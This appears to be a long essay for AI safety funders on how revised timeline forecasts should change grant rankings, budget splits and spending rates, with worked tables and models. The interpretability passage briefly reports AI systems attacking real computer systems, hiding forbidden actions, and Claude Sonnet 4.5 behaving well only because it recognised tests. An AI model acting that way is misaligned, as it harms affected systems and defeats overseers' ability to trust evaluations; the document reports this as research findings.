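| Project A | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the tools are ready in time | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Usefulness then | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance nobody else supplies them | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Score | 6 | 4 | 2 |

With middle arrival, the companies have had more time to build their own tools, so the score drops by a third. With late arrival, the AI systems have also changed, and the tools are only half as useful.

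The fund scores Project B and the training programme, Project C, in the same way. It then weights each score by the probability of that arrival date:

| Project | Early | Middle | Late | Expected score before METR's report (20/40/40%) | Expected score after it (40/40/20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitoring tools | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| B: theory | 0 | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| C: training | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

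For Project B after the report, for example, the sum is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0.

Project A has moved from last place to first, overtaking B, but B has lost less than a third of its expected value. A board that saw only the rankings might cancel B, even though it is still worth nearly as much per dollar as A.

The fund moved 20 percentage points of probability from late arrival to early arrival, so each project's expected score changes by 0.2 times the difference between its early and late scores. Project A gains 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8, B loses 1.6 and C loses 1.2. The expected score of a project that scores the same at every date would not change.

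Project D, the safety software that companies might build anyway, scores 6 at every date if the fund ignores that possibility. If the chance that others will build it is 20%, its score is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, which would put it ahead of A. If the chance is 80%, its score is 1.2 and it comes last. The difference of 3.6 is more than twice the largest change that the new forecast caused, so the fund would learn more about Project D's value from an afternoon of calls to the companies than from a month of reading about timelines.

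### Two interpretability teams change direction

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that Anthropic needs interpretability for its current safety work. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people will have to inspect their internal activity directly. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved in serious ways, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better.

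This is close to the calculation above, although arrival dates matter less here than one might expect. The team mostly changed its view of what it could finish and how useful the results would be.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems on which researchers can measure progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. It had hoped that detectors built from these features would be more reliable on unfamiliar data, but mostly they weren't. The paper also discusses a success at Anthropic that needed only a partial understanding of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed some of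 that recognition inside the model, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The method that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values results within two to five. But it would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were twenty years away, because it thinks research with feedback goes faster. So a funder shouldn't treat either team's decision as independent evidence for short timelines.

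A foundation should not automatically copy the priorities of leading company teams. When two of these teams turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical tools, practical tools get more support without the foundation's money, and reverse-engineering gets less. A foundation could agree with both teams about their own priorities and still decide to fund more of the work they left. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop.

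The odds on that bet may also be improving. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in each neuron. Cammarata went back to an early image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in language models add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

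Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still some way from explaining a whole model. But a fund that gave up on this research because networks looked too tangled to understand should reconsider it, regardless of when it expects advanced AI to arrive.

### The case for slow research

Project B's score of 0 with early arrival assumes that a half-finished theory is useless. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputes this. He expects AI systems to take over much of alignment research, and thinks they will do better on questions that people have already begun to clarify. Without such a start, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He therefore considers even work that would take humans decades worth starting now. He is thinking of subjects such as decision theory and agent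 foundations (the theory of what it is to be a rational agent), more than interpretability or AI control, which can produce useful results sooner.

One of his readers objected that somebody has to direct the AI researchers to the unfinished theory, and the leaders of AI companies may not be interested in it. Another answered that outside researchers could do the work themselves with publicly available models. That holds only if companies keep selling access to their best models and don't reserve most of their computing power for their own research. A harsher critic thought that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and that a mistaken theory could do harm by sending AI researchers in the wrong direction.

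In the example, if the theory keeps a tenth of its late-arrival value, Project B's early score rises from 0 to 0.8 and its expected score is 4.3, just below A's 4.4. The projects tie if B's early score is 1, and B leads by 0.4 if it is 2. So one can accept most of the critic's discount and still find the two projects about equally good.

Nesov's argument is weaker for a programme whose researchers don't write their ideas down. To be useful to a successor, Project B's researchers would have to record the problem, the approaches that failed and some way of recognising a correct answer. A way of recognising a correct answer matters most if the successor is an AI system that people don't fully trust. The argument also doesn't apply to every slow project. As someone noted in a reply, AI may soon make engineering much easier, which is a reason to postpone projects that consist mostly of engineering.

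### When dates hardly matter

Some people doubt that funders need to revise their priorities when forecasts change. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) argued that building, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any time would take about 18 months at most. If AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) is further away than that, researchers should work on better ideas and deeper understanding. His threshold for training new people was about five years. Whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter enormously for humanity's chances, but on this argument it shouldn't change what a researcher works on now.

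In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, similarly thought that knowing the exact year of AGI would affect some decisions, but that a shift of a few years in the date by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving probably wouldn't. The manager asked a critic to name grant decisions that the fund had got wrong because its timelines were too long. The critic named organisations and people they thought deserved money, but didn't know who had applied.

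Both were largely right about the revisions people were discussing in 2022, when many forecasts ranged over decades. A four-year programme finishes in time whether arrival is 10 or 30 years away. Even a revision involving somewhat nearer dates may not alter a ranking. If the example fund had moved 20 percentage points from late to middle arrival, its probabilities for early, middle and late arrival would have gone from 20%, 40% and 40% to 20%, 60% and 20%. Projects A, B and C would then have scored 4.0, 5.2 and 4.6, leaving their ranking unchanged.

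Dates also matter little for research that is useful whenever advanced AI arrives. johnswentworth expects most good foundational work to be like this, because it solves problems that hold up many approaches, including practical ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that projects meant for early arrival build up a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI arrives late. But the essay also says that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if time is short, while a strong AI safety community in China is worth more if there is time to build it.

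The argument fails when a forecast moves probability across a project's lead time. By December 2026 the AI Futures forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, well within johnswentworth's 18 months. When a reader asked what he would do if an idea took five years to put into practice, he agreed that he would care about the chance of AGI within roughly five years. Project B needs four years, so by his reasoning the fund should care about the chance of AGI within the next four.

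johnswentworth also thought it more useful to ask what the first dangerous AI would look like than when it would arrive. Daniel Paleka had objected that the two questions are linked, because if dangerous AI arrives soon, the systems that matter will probably resemble today's, and interpretability methods developed on today's models might fail completely on a different architecture. johnswentworth agreed that the architecture is highly relevant, but thought it a separate question from the date. He told another reader, Adam Jermyn, that the architecture influences the date, not the other way round. That seems right, but a funder doesn't need to know which causes which. If early arrival usually comes with familiar architectures, tools for those architectures deserve a higher score in the early column.

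### Checking the ranking

All the scores in the example are invented, and a real fund's scores would be partly invented too. Decimal points make them look more precise than they are. After the revision, Project A leads B by 0.4. That lead disappears if A's early score drops from 6 to 5 or B's middle score rises from 6 to 7, and nobody can score a theory programme to within one point out of ten.

The simplest check is to vary the scores and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose each of the six scores for A and B is equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low, which gives 729 combinations. With the new probabilities, A beats B in about 66% of them, ties in 11% and loses in 24%. With the old probabilities, no combination puts A ahead of B. The fund therefore had good grounds for preferring B in October, but has only a weak preference for A in December.

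The fund should also vary the probabilities. If middle arrival stays at 40%, A overtakes B once the probability of early arrival exceeds about 37%, which is close to the fund's figure of 40%. Tadepalli's doubts about METR's report, which concern how much computing power Anthropic's researchers had for their experiments, are enough to change which project comes first. If the fund had accepted them and settled on 29%, 43% and 29%, Project B would still be first with 4.9, followed by C with 4.4 and A with 4.0.

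Some errors, such as counting the same news twice, won't show up when the fund varies its numbers by a point. After reading an alarming forecast, a grantmaker may lower Project B's late score because "there's no time for theory", even though that score already assumes there is time. The forecast should change the probabilities, and the score should change only if the grantmaker has learned something about the theory.

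A scale that stops at 10 can also hide the best reason for funding a project, because it can't show that B might produce a result many times as valuable as anything A could build. Giving B a late score of 30 instead of 8 would raise its expected score to 8.4, nearly twice A's, even after the revision. Perhaps nobody at the fund believes B deserves a 30, but they should discuss it before relying on the totals. They should also write down their scores separately before anyone sees the totals.

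## Dividing money between early and late arrival of powerful AI

After METR's report, the example fund's expected scores are 4.4 for Project A's monitoring tools, 4.0 for Project B's theory and 3.8 for Project C's training programme. With scores this close, it would be rash to put the whole $100 million into A. But the fund has to decide how much of the money to spend preparing for early arrival, and people who agree about the forecasts can disagree about that.

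### The case for concentrating on early arrival

A dollar may do more good if powerful AI arrives soon. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, gives two reasons, both from Greenblatt. If AI arrives late, many more people will probably be working on the problem by then, including world leaders, so each contribution will matter less. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because we probably know which companies and countries will build the systems and roughly how, while researchers planning for 2040 have to guess.

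The essay turns this into numbers. It starts from the dates of the decisions that will matter most for how AI turns out, which may come before or after arrival itself. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough split of their importance across four periods. The essay multiplies the period before 2029 by 3 and the period after 2036 by ⅓, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
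|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Weight | 3 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Share after weighting | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The shares depend mostly on the weights. These come from an internal Coefficient survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question, and according to the essay they may be completely wrong. With weights of 1.5 and ⅔ instead, the shares would be about 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, which is close to an even split.

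### Ord's case for a mixed portfolio

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. But he thinks that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it.

Ord argues for slow work mainly because some of it compounds. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago one researcher was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Judged over three years, most projects like these would have looked worse than something quicker.

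Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with unlimited time. A slow project that is three times as good as the fast alternative is worth choosing if it has more than a one in three chance of finishing in time. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

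That guess depends on Ord's forecast. A funder who gives a 70% chance of arrival within five years should expect the book to keep only 30% of its value, so it would have to be more than three times as good as the alternative. Some slow projects are that good, but far fewer than would be worth funding under Ord's forecast. He also acknowledges that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can count against slow projects even more than the risk of finishing too late.

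Ord also points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies, governments and core technology may be different. Today's language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote. Money meant for late arrival should therefore go to things that would still be useful after such changes, such as trained people or general theory, rather than to a ten-year plan to influence one company's safety team.

### Comparing 2027 with 2035

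In January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published a Forethought research note on leverage, which they define as how much good a strategy would do if AI arrived at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. For work to prevent AI systems from taking control, leverage is the reduction in the chance of a takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Arguments about timelines usually cover only the reduction in risk, so Taylor and MacAskill also tried to estimate the value of the future.

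They considered three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one means avoiding several kinds of failure. Each estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given success in the rows above it, and multiplied the results:

| Chance, if there is no AI takeover | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
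|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group ends up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

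The future is about 30% more valuable if powerful AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and about 50% more valuable by MacAskill's. Both rate arrival in 2045 well below arrival in 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. So a funder who could cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should favor the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the chance by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that one.

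Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. They are less convinced that funders can. If powerful AI arrives soon, the field would run short of people before money, and new projects couldn't grow fast enough to spend tens of billions well. With more time, organisations can expand, and funders may be able to pay for large numbers of controllable AI systems to do research. They therefore advise funders who want to prevent an AI takeover to focus on powerful AI arriving closer to 2035. They tentatively favour even later dates, such as 2045, for work on improving the future in other ways.

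The 30% to 50% figure is a weak basis for moving money. More than four-fifths of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two rows of estimates, on values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection. They warn that they could easily have ranked short timelines first with a slightly different model or on another day. They agree that 2035 is better than 2027 even though their estimates of the value of the future differ almost fivefold, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they were working together.

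Taylor and MacAskill's argument about how much money the field can absorb is better, though the pace of Coefficient Giving's commitments in summer 2026 suggests that money can move faster than they feared. That pace doesn't show whether grantees can spend the money well within two years. The end of 2027 was also nearly two years away when they wrote and is now about thirteen months away, so a new grant can do less by then than a grant made in January could.

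A funder still has to multiply leverage by probability. If its money could reduce risk equally in both scenarios, and it thought powerful AI was more than one and a half times as likely to arrive around 2027 as around 2035, it would favour 2027 even on MacAskill's figures. The AI Futures forecasters' estimates have probably met that probability threshold since November, but Ord's published forecast doesn't.

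The note is also relevant to the weights in *Timelines to what?*. If the people who answered Coefficient's survey hadn't considered how good the future would be after a success, a discount of a third would lower the early weight from 3 to 2. The period before 2029 would then get 34% instead of 44%. The dates don't match exactly, and both inputs are guesses, but combining them still gives early arrival more than twice the share its decision importance alone would justify.

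### Why a small revision should move some of the money

The example fund can avoid much of this dispute if its projects have diminishing returns. Project A will hire the best available engineers first, so its later millions will achieve less, and the same is true of money spent on theorists and trainees.

Suppose that results grow with the square root of money, so that four times the money doubles the result. If a project has score *s* and receives *x* million dollars, it produces:

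value = s × √x

A little more money then adds *s* / (2√*x*) per million. The best division makes this rate equal for every project, since otherwise the fund could gain by moving money from one to another. That requires √*x* to be proportional to *s*, so each project's share should be proportional to the square of its score.

Before METR's report, Projects A, B and C scored 3.6, 5.6 and 5.0. The squares are 12.96, 31.36 and 25, which gives shares of about 19%, 45% and 36%. After the report, the scores of 4.4, 4.0 and 3.8 give 39%, 32% and 29%. (Project D is left out, because the fund hasn't yet found out whether companies will build its software anyway.)

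Other assumptions about returns give different shares:

| How results grow with money | A / B / C before the report | A / B / C after it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of money adds the same amount | 25 / 39 / 35% | 36 / 33 / 31% |
| Doubling the money adds 41% (the square root) | 19 / 45 / 36% | 39 / 32 / 29% |
| Doubling the money adds 74% | 7 / 60 / 34% | 48 / 30 / 23% |
| Doubling the money doubles the result | 0 / 100 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |

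With constant returns, in the last row, the fund should give everything to the top project, so even a small revision moves all the money if it puts a different project first. The less returns diminish, the more a revision changes the shares. A funder that wants to move most of its budget after one report should ask whether it believes the new top project could use the last $50 million as well as the first.

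Getting the division slightly wrong loses little value. With the new scores and square-root returns, the best division produces a total value of 70.6. If the fund ignored METR's report and kept the old shares, it would get 68.7, which is under 3% less, but if it overreacted and gave everything to A, it would get 44, which is 38% less.

Funders still need to revise their shares when forecasts change greatly. If the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival changed to 80%, 10% and 10%, keeping the old shares would result in a 24% loss.

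Projects also have a minimum useful size, which the square root doesn't reflect. If B needed at least $35 million to assemble a working group of theorists, its new share of $32 million would be too little. The fund should then give B $35 million and split the rest between A and C. This would barely lower the total, whereas dropping B would lower it by 18%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a practical version of this method, which Mowshowitz describes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). For each organisation, each evaluator draws a curve showing how much they value an extra dollar at each level of funding. Each evaluator's next dollar then goes to the organisation where they value it most. Evaluators have to say at what point an organisation they like has enough money, but they don't have to assume a square-root curve.

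### A separate team for early arrival

Coefficient Giving divides its AI money among several teams. Claire Zabel started one in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI comes within the next few years. The others cover themes such as governance or technical safety, and hedge across possible arrival dates.

Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks) describes Zabel's team as pursuing new projects that the other teams don't cover well enough and that would matter especially if time is short. The team can also do its own research, recruit founders or work with companies when a grant isn't the best tool.

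A separate team for early arrival makes somebody responsible for preparing for it. In a single mixed portfolio, an unusual project that would be useful only if AI arrived in 2028 has to compete for a grantmaker's attention with renewals of well-known organisations, and it will often lose. A separate team also partly protects slow work, since the thematic teams don't have to rebuild their plans each time a forecaster publishes a new estimate.

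Having a separate short-timelines team also makes the overall split between early and late arrival harder to see and change. A fund with one list of scores can recalculate its shares in an afternoon, but moving a fifth of the budget between teams takes money, and perhaps staff, from one of the managers. People who join a short-timelines team probably expect early arrival, so they are unlikely to be the first to argue that their team has grown too large. Meanwhile, the thematic teams may start to leave early arrival to the short-timelines team.

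Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, seems to have seen this problem. Its late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, lists as an example task writing a memo on how much of the division's work was a bet on short timelines and how the division could shift in either direction. Coefficient evidently didn't think the answer was obvious from its budget.

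A funder can keep separate teams in balance by comparing their borderline decisions. Each team could name the weakest project it funded last quarter and the strongest one it turned down. If the short-timelines team rejected something better than the technical safety team's weakest grant, money should move towards early arrival, and in the reverse case it should move back. The square-root division is based on the same rule, but this comparison doesn't require anyone to know the shape of the curves.

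A separate team would be excessive for the example fund, which has $100 million and a handful of staff. The fund could get most of the benefit by asking one grantmaker to look for projects that are useful only if powerful AI arrives early, and then judging those projects alongside all the others.

### The mix across the whole field

So far the example fund has divided its money as if it were the only funder. But returns on a kind of work diminish as total spending on it grows, so the fund should care more about how the whole field divides its money than about how it divides its own.

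Suppose other funders already spend $900 million on the same three kinds of work, with $540 million going to monitoring tools and $180 million each to theory and training. Suppose also that the fund's scores don't yet account for this money. The fund's $100 million brings the total to $1 billion. Under the new scores, $389 million of that should go to monitoring tools, $321 million to theory and $290 million to training. Monitoring tools already get more than that from other funders, so the fund should give them nothing, even though they have the highest score. It should give about $62 million to theory and about $38 million to training.

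Coefficient Giving can't do this, because it provides about half of the field's money and its mix of projects largely determines the field's. It has to fund work for both early and late arrival itself. Moving a fifth of its expected $1 billion from slow projects to fast ones would shift $200 million, equal to Longview Philanthropy's entire target for the year, according to Manifund. Smaller funders would struggle to replace that money for slow projects, even if they all noticed the gap at once.

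Nobody seems to know how the field's current work is divided between early and late arrival. Ord suspects that too little of it needs five years or more, but he says he isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to see. *Timelines to what?* says instead that the field may not be far from the essay's weighted shares, which put 44% on the period before 2029. Neither source counts the grants. A funder could make a rough count from public grant lists by scoring each large grant for early and late arrival, as the example fund scored its projects. Many grants would score well for both. Coefficient's lists omit some of its biggest grants, which would distort the result.

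Until someone does this, a small funder has only a modest reason to lean towards slow work. Coefficient has a team for early arrival and none for late arrival, and two leading interpretability teams have moved towards practical tools. But Coefficient's thematic teams also pay for training and theory, and the person who leads its AI safety grantmaking thinks most of its work would be worth doing even under long timelines.

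### Funders who follow the same forecasters

Funders can offset each other's mistakes about when powerful AI will arrive only if they form their views separately, so that some expect it too early and others too late. *Timelines to what?* takes its split of decision importance from Greenblatt and basically defers to him on capability timelines. If several funders also defer to him, an error in his forecasts moves all of their money in the same direction.

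Deferring to a good forecaster still makes sense for each funder, even when it doesn't help the field as a whole. Suppose nine funders of equal size would each typically misjudge the chance of early arrival by 15 percentage points working alone, while a professional forecaster would misjudge it by 5. Each funder that copies the forecaster cuts its own error by two-thirds. But if the nine funders work independently, their errors partly cancel, and the average of their estimates is also off by about 5 points, so the field gains nothing from the copying. With twenty independent funders, the average would be off by only about 3 points, so copying would make the field less accurate.

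Real funders' errors are never fully independent, because they read much of the same evidence. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and SFF gave it $451,000 the same month, according to Epoch's list of donors. METR used Epoch's capability index in its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and the AI Futures Project used it in its forecast from revenue. Funders are right to pay for shared data, since they could not each collect their own. But if the index overstated progress, most of the field would overreact together.

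Funders can keep their interpretations separate. Before reading the next AI Futures update, a funder could write down what it thinks METR's latest figures imply. Some forecasters also try to publish what they would believe if they ignored other people's forecasts, which stops people from growing more confident in a view just because others repeat it. Funders should still tell each other which grants they plan to make. Otherwise, five of them may each decide to fill the same training programme's funding gap.

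### Whether independent evaluators add anything

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers the best test of whether separate judgement improves on the largest funder's. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes twelve part-time evaluators, in three tracks, advising a single funder, Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026, in effect paying for a second opinion on where to give.

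The evaluators changed where the money went. Manifund reports that SFF had expected its Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track recommended $31 million, about half of the round. This difference doesn't show that the evaluators' opinions were good.

Their process is much lighter than Coefficient's. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, writes that evaluators are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, and that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications, which leaves about nine minutes for each. He spent more than 30 hours, and several times that in some past rounds, but still thought the process was breaking down.

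In spring 2026, while Coefficient was advertising for grantmakers, an occasional SFF evaluator told Coefficient's staff that if people can give away millions of dollars well with a month or two of part-time work, Coefficient should be able to do the same and needn't be so short of staff. If they can't, the evaluator argued, SFF may be doing more harm than good and should perhaps stop.

A senior Coefficient grantmaker answered that many of SFF's grantees were organisations Coefficient was already happy to fund. Some still had funding gaps because they wanted more than one funder, or because Coefficient hadn't had time to look at their new plans. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. In a few cases the grantmaker knew something specific against a grantee, and wondered whether SFF's evaluators would have made the same choice with more time. The grantmaker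 also said that much of Coefficient's work is now finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. SFF can be useful without better judgement than Coefficient's, by funding good work that is stuck in a queue. That is a case for more capacity, but it doesn't support the idea that a second opinion is valuable in itself. When Coefficient has unfavourable private information about a grantee, SFF's independence is a handicap. Another participant suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which applications fall into which group. This would prevent some mistakes but make SFF's opinion less independent.

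A second opinion seems most likely to help with projects that Coefficient hasn't examined, or that it rejects because of a general view that others don't share. Mowshowitz argues that large regranting organisations miss small and strange opportunities and make correlated mistakes. He has a financial interest, since Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct, but the argument is plausible. The best evidence would come from comparing, some years later, the projects that one funder supported and the other turned down.

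Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) aren't fully independent of each other. In an earlier round, SFF had them discuss their evaluations and update them until the end of the last meeting. Discussion lets an evaluator who knows an applicant well correct the others, but it also lets one confident evaluator's AI timelines influence the rest of the group. SFF's Speculation Grants are more independent. By Manifund's count, around 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away outside the timetable of the main rounds.

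The example fund could borrow from that model by giving two outsiders $2 million each to spend as they think best. At least one should have timelines closer to Ord's than to the AI Futures Project's, since the fund's own staff already read the AI Futures updates.

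## Deciding how much to spend now and how much to keep

The example fund has worked out how to split $100 million between monitoring tools, theory and training, but it doesn't have to spend it all this year. Money it keeps can earn a return, and in a year the fund will know more about AI and its applicants. But grants made then may come too late to help. Revising the forecast towards an earlier arrival of advanced AI raises that risk, so it affects when the fund should make grants as well as which ones.

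### A rule for one year

Suppose a funder has one more dollar, which it can grant now or invest and grant in a year's time. Waiting is better if

(1 + investment growth) × (1 − chance that arrival comes first) × relative effectiveness > 1

Relative effectiveness is how much good a dollar will do next year, if there is still time, compared with a dollar this year. It falls if other donors will have funded the best opportunities by then, and rises if the funder will have better information or more staff.

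With 30% growth, a 20% chance of arrival within the year and relative effectiveness of 0.9, the product is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.94, so the funder should spend the dollar. With 60% growth, the product is 1.15, so the funder should keep it. The break-even point is 39% growth, which few investments offer. With 8.5% growth, roughly the historical return on shares in large American companies, the funder should keep the dollar only if it expects next year's grants to be at least 15% better than this year's.

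Suppose the example fund thinks that half of the early-arrival cases would fall within the next year. After METR's report, the fund raised its probability of early arrival from 20% to 40%, so its probability of arrival within the year rose from 10% to 20%. If the fund expects 30% growth, the product falls from 1.05 to 0.94, which changes a weak reason to keep the dollar into a weak reason to spend it.

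That conclusion applies to one dollar. It doesn't mean the fund should spend all $100 million at once, because grantmakers can assess only so many proposals in a year and good organisations can hire only so many people. Suppose that results grow with the square root of each year's spending, and that the fund must finish within two years. Before the report, the best plan was to spend $54 million now and $60 million next year, including growth. After the report, the best plan is to spend $60 million now and $52 million next year. The revision brings forward about $6 million. It would bring forward more if this year's and next year's grants competed for the same few opportunities.

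Keeping money also has option value, since the fund can decide later with more information. Project D, the safety software that companies might build anyway, scores 6 if they don't build it and 0 if they do. With even odds its expected score is 3, below Project A's 4.4. If the companies will reveal their plans within the year, the fund can wait, then pay for D if nobody else will and for A otherwise. The average score is then 5.2, or 1.18 times A's score today. Even with 8.5% growth and a 20% chance of arrival, the product is 1.03, just enough to justify waiting. If the fund can learn the plans now by asking the companies, it should do that instead.

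The rule treats money as worthless after arrival. If a dollar could still do some good then, keeping it quickly becomes more attractive. In the 30% growth example, waiting becomes the better choice once a dollar after arrival is worth about a quarter as much as a dollar today. Most of the disagreement among funders in 2026 is about how much a dollar will be worth after arrival.

### Two models of the whole spending schedule

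Two older models extend the calculation over decades. Michael Dickens built the simpler one in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* It treats all donors as a single donor who decides every ten years how much money to spend on safety research and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and everyone dies if the donor hasn't funded enough research by then. Otherwise humanity survives, and the donor can spend what remains on other good things, with diminishing returns.

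The model tracks the donors' money and the research they have bought. Its six inputs are the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for each of two unknowns, the date of AGI and the amount of research needed. Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, which have long tails of high values. The model assumes that spending produces research instantly.

If the median date is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

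Those rates are low mainly because the donors value the money they have left after AGI. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave that money no value, and the best schedule was to spend far more each decade, in some cases everything. The earlier draft is probably the better guide for a foundation that exists to pay for alignment research.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model and reached much higher rates. It has three state variables: money, research, and influence over the people developing AI. A single funder decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. With their default settings, research changes by

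growth in research per year = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of the existing research

New research grows with spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to that year's new research. The subtracted term accounts for old results that stop being relevant, the shelf-life problem described earlier. Influence has steeper diminishing returns than research, loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

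In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies the probability of that date by the chance of success then, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. It adds up the results, and the best spending schedule is the one with the highest total.

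These are the average shares of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Timelines matter most in the hard case because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly. If it is far off, modest spending achieves almost nothing, and it is better to save for an effort large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its money because it can reach the steep part sooner.

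Faster investment growth raises the best spending rate in this model, although it is a reason to wait in the one-year rule. The rate rises presumably because a funder whose remaining money grows quickly can spend a larger share now and still have plenty later.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field spends no more than about 3% a year, which they thought was too low in almost every case. With a 2030 median, the best schedule beat a constant 4% a year by 12% to 39%. The choice hardly mattered in the hard case with a 2050 median, where the advantage was less than 2%.

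The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes estimating some of them. When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best simple schedule was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Those rates are much closer to Dickens's than to the roughly 30% in the first column of the table, partly because the random version included many worlds with late arrival.

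### What 2026 has overtaken

Neither model can represent the forecasts funders now read. Dickens's model uses ten-year steps, which are too coarse to show a forecast changing by eighteen months. Cook and Corlouer's shortest timelines had a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. Cook and Corlouer's distribution also starts from zero and gives very little probability to the next few years. They wrote of a variant of their model that giving those years more weight would inevitably raise the initial spending rate.

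They also assumed that AI progress doesn't affect alignment research. That was a reasonable simplification in 2022, but AI systems now write much of the code for this research and run many of its experiments. The model also leaves out research that the funder hasn't paid for. They expected this omission to be its biggest weakness, and AI companies now do a great deal of such research.

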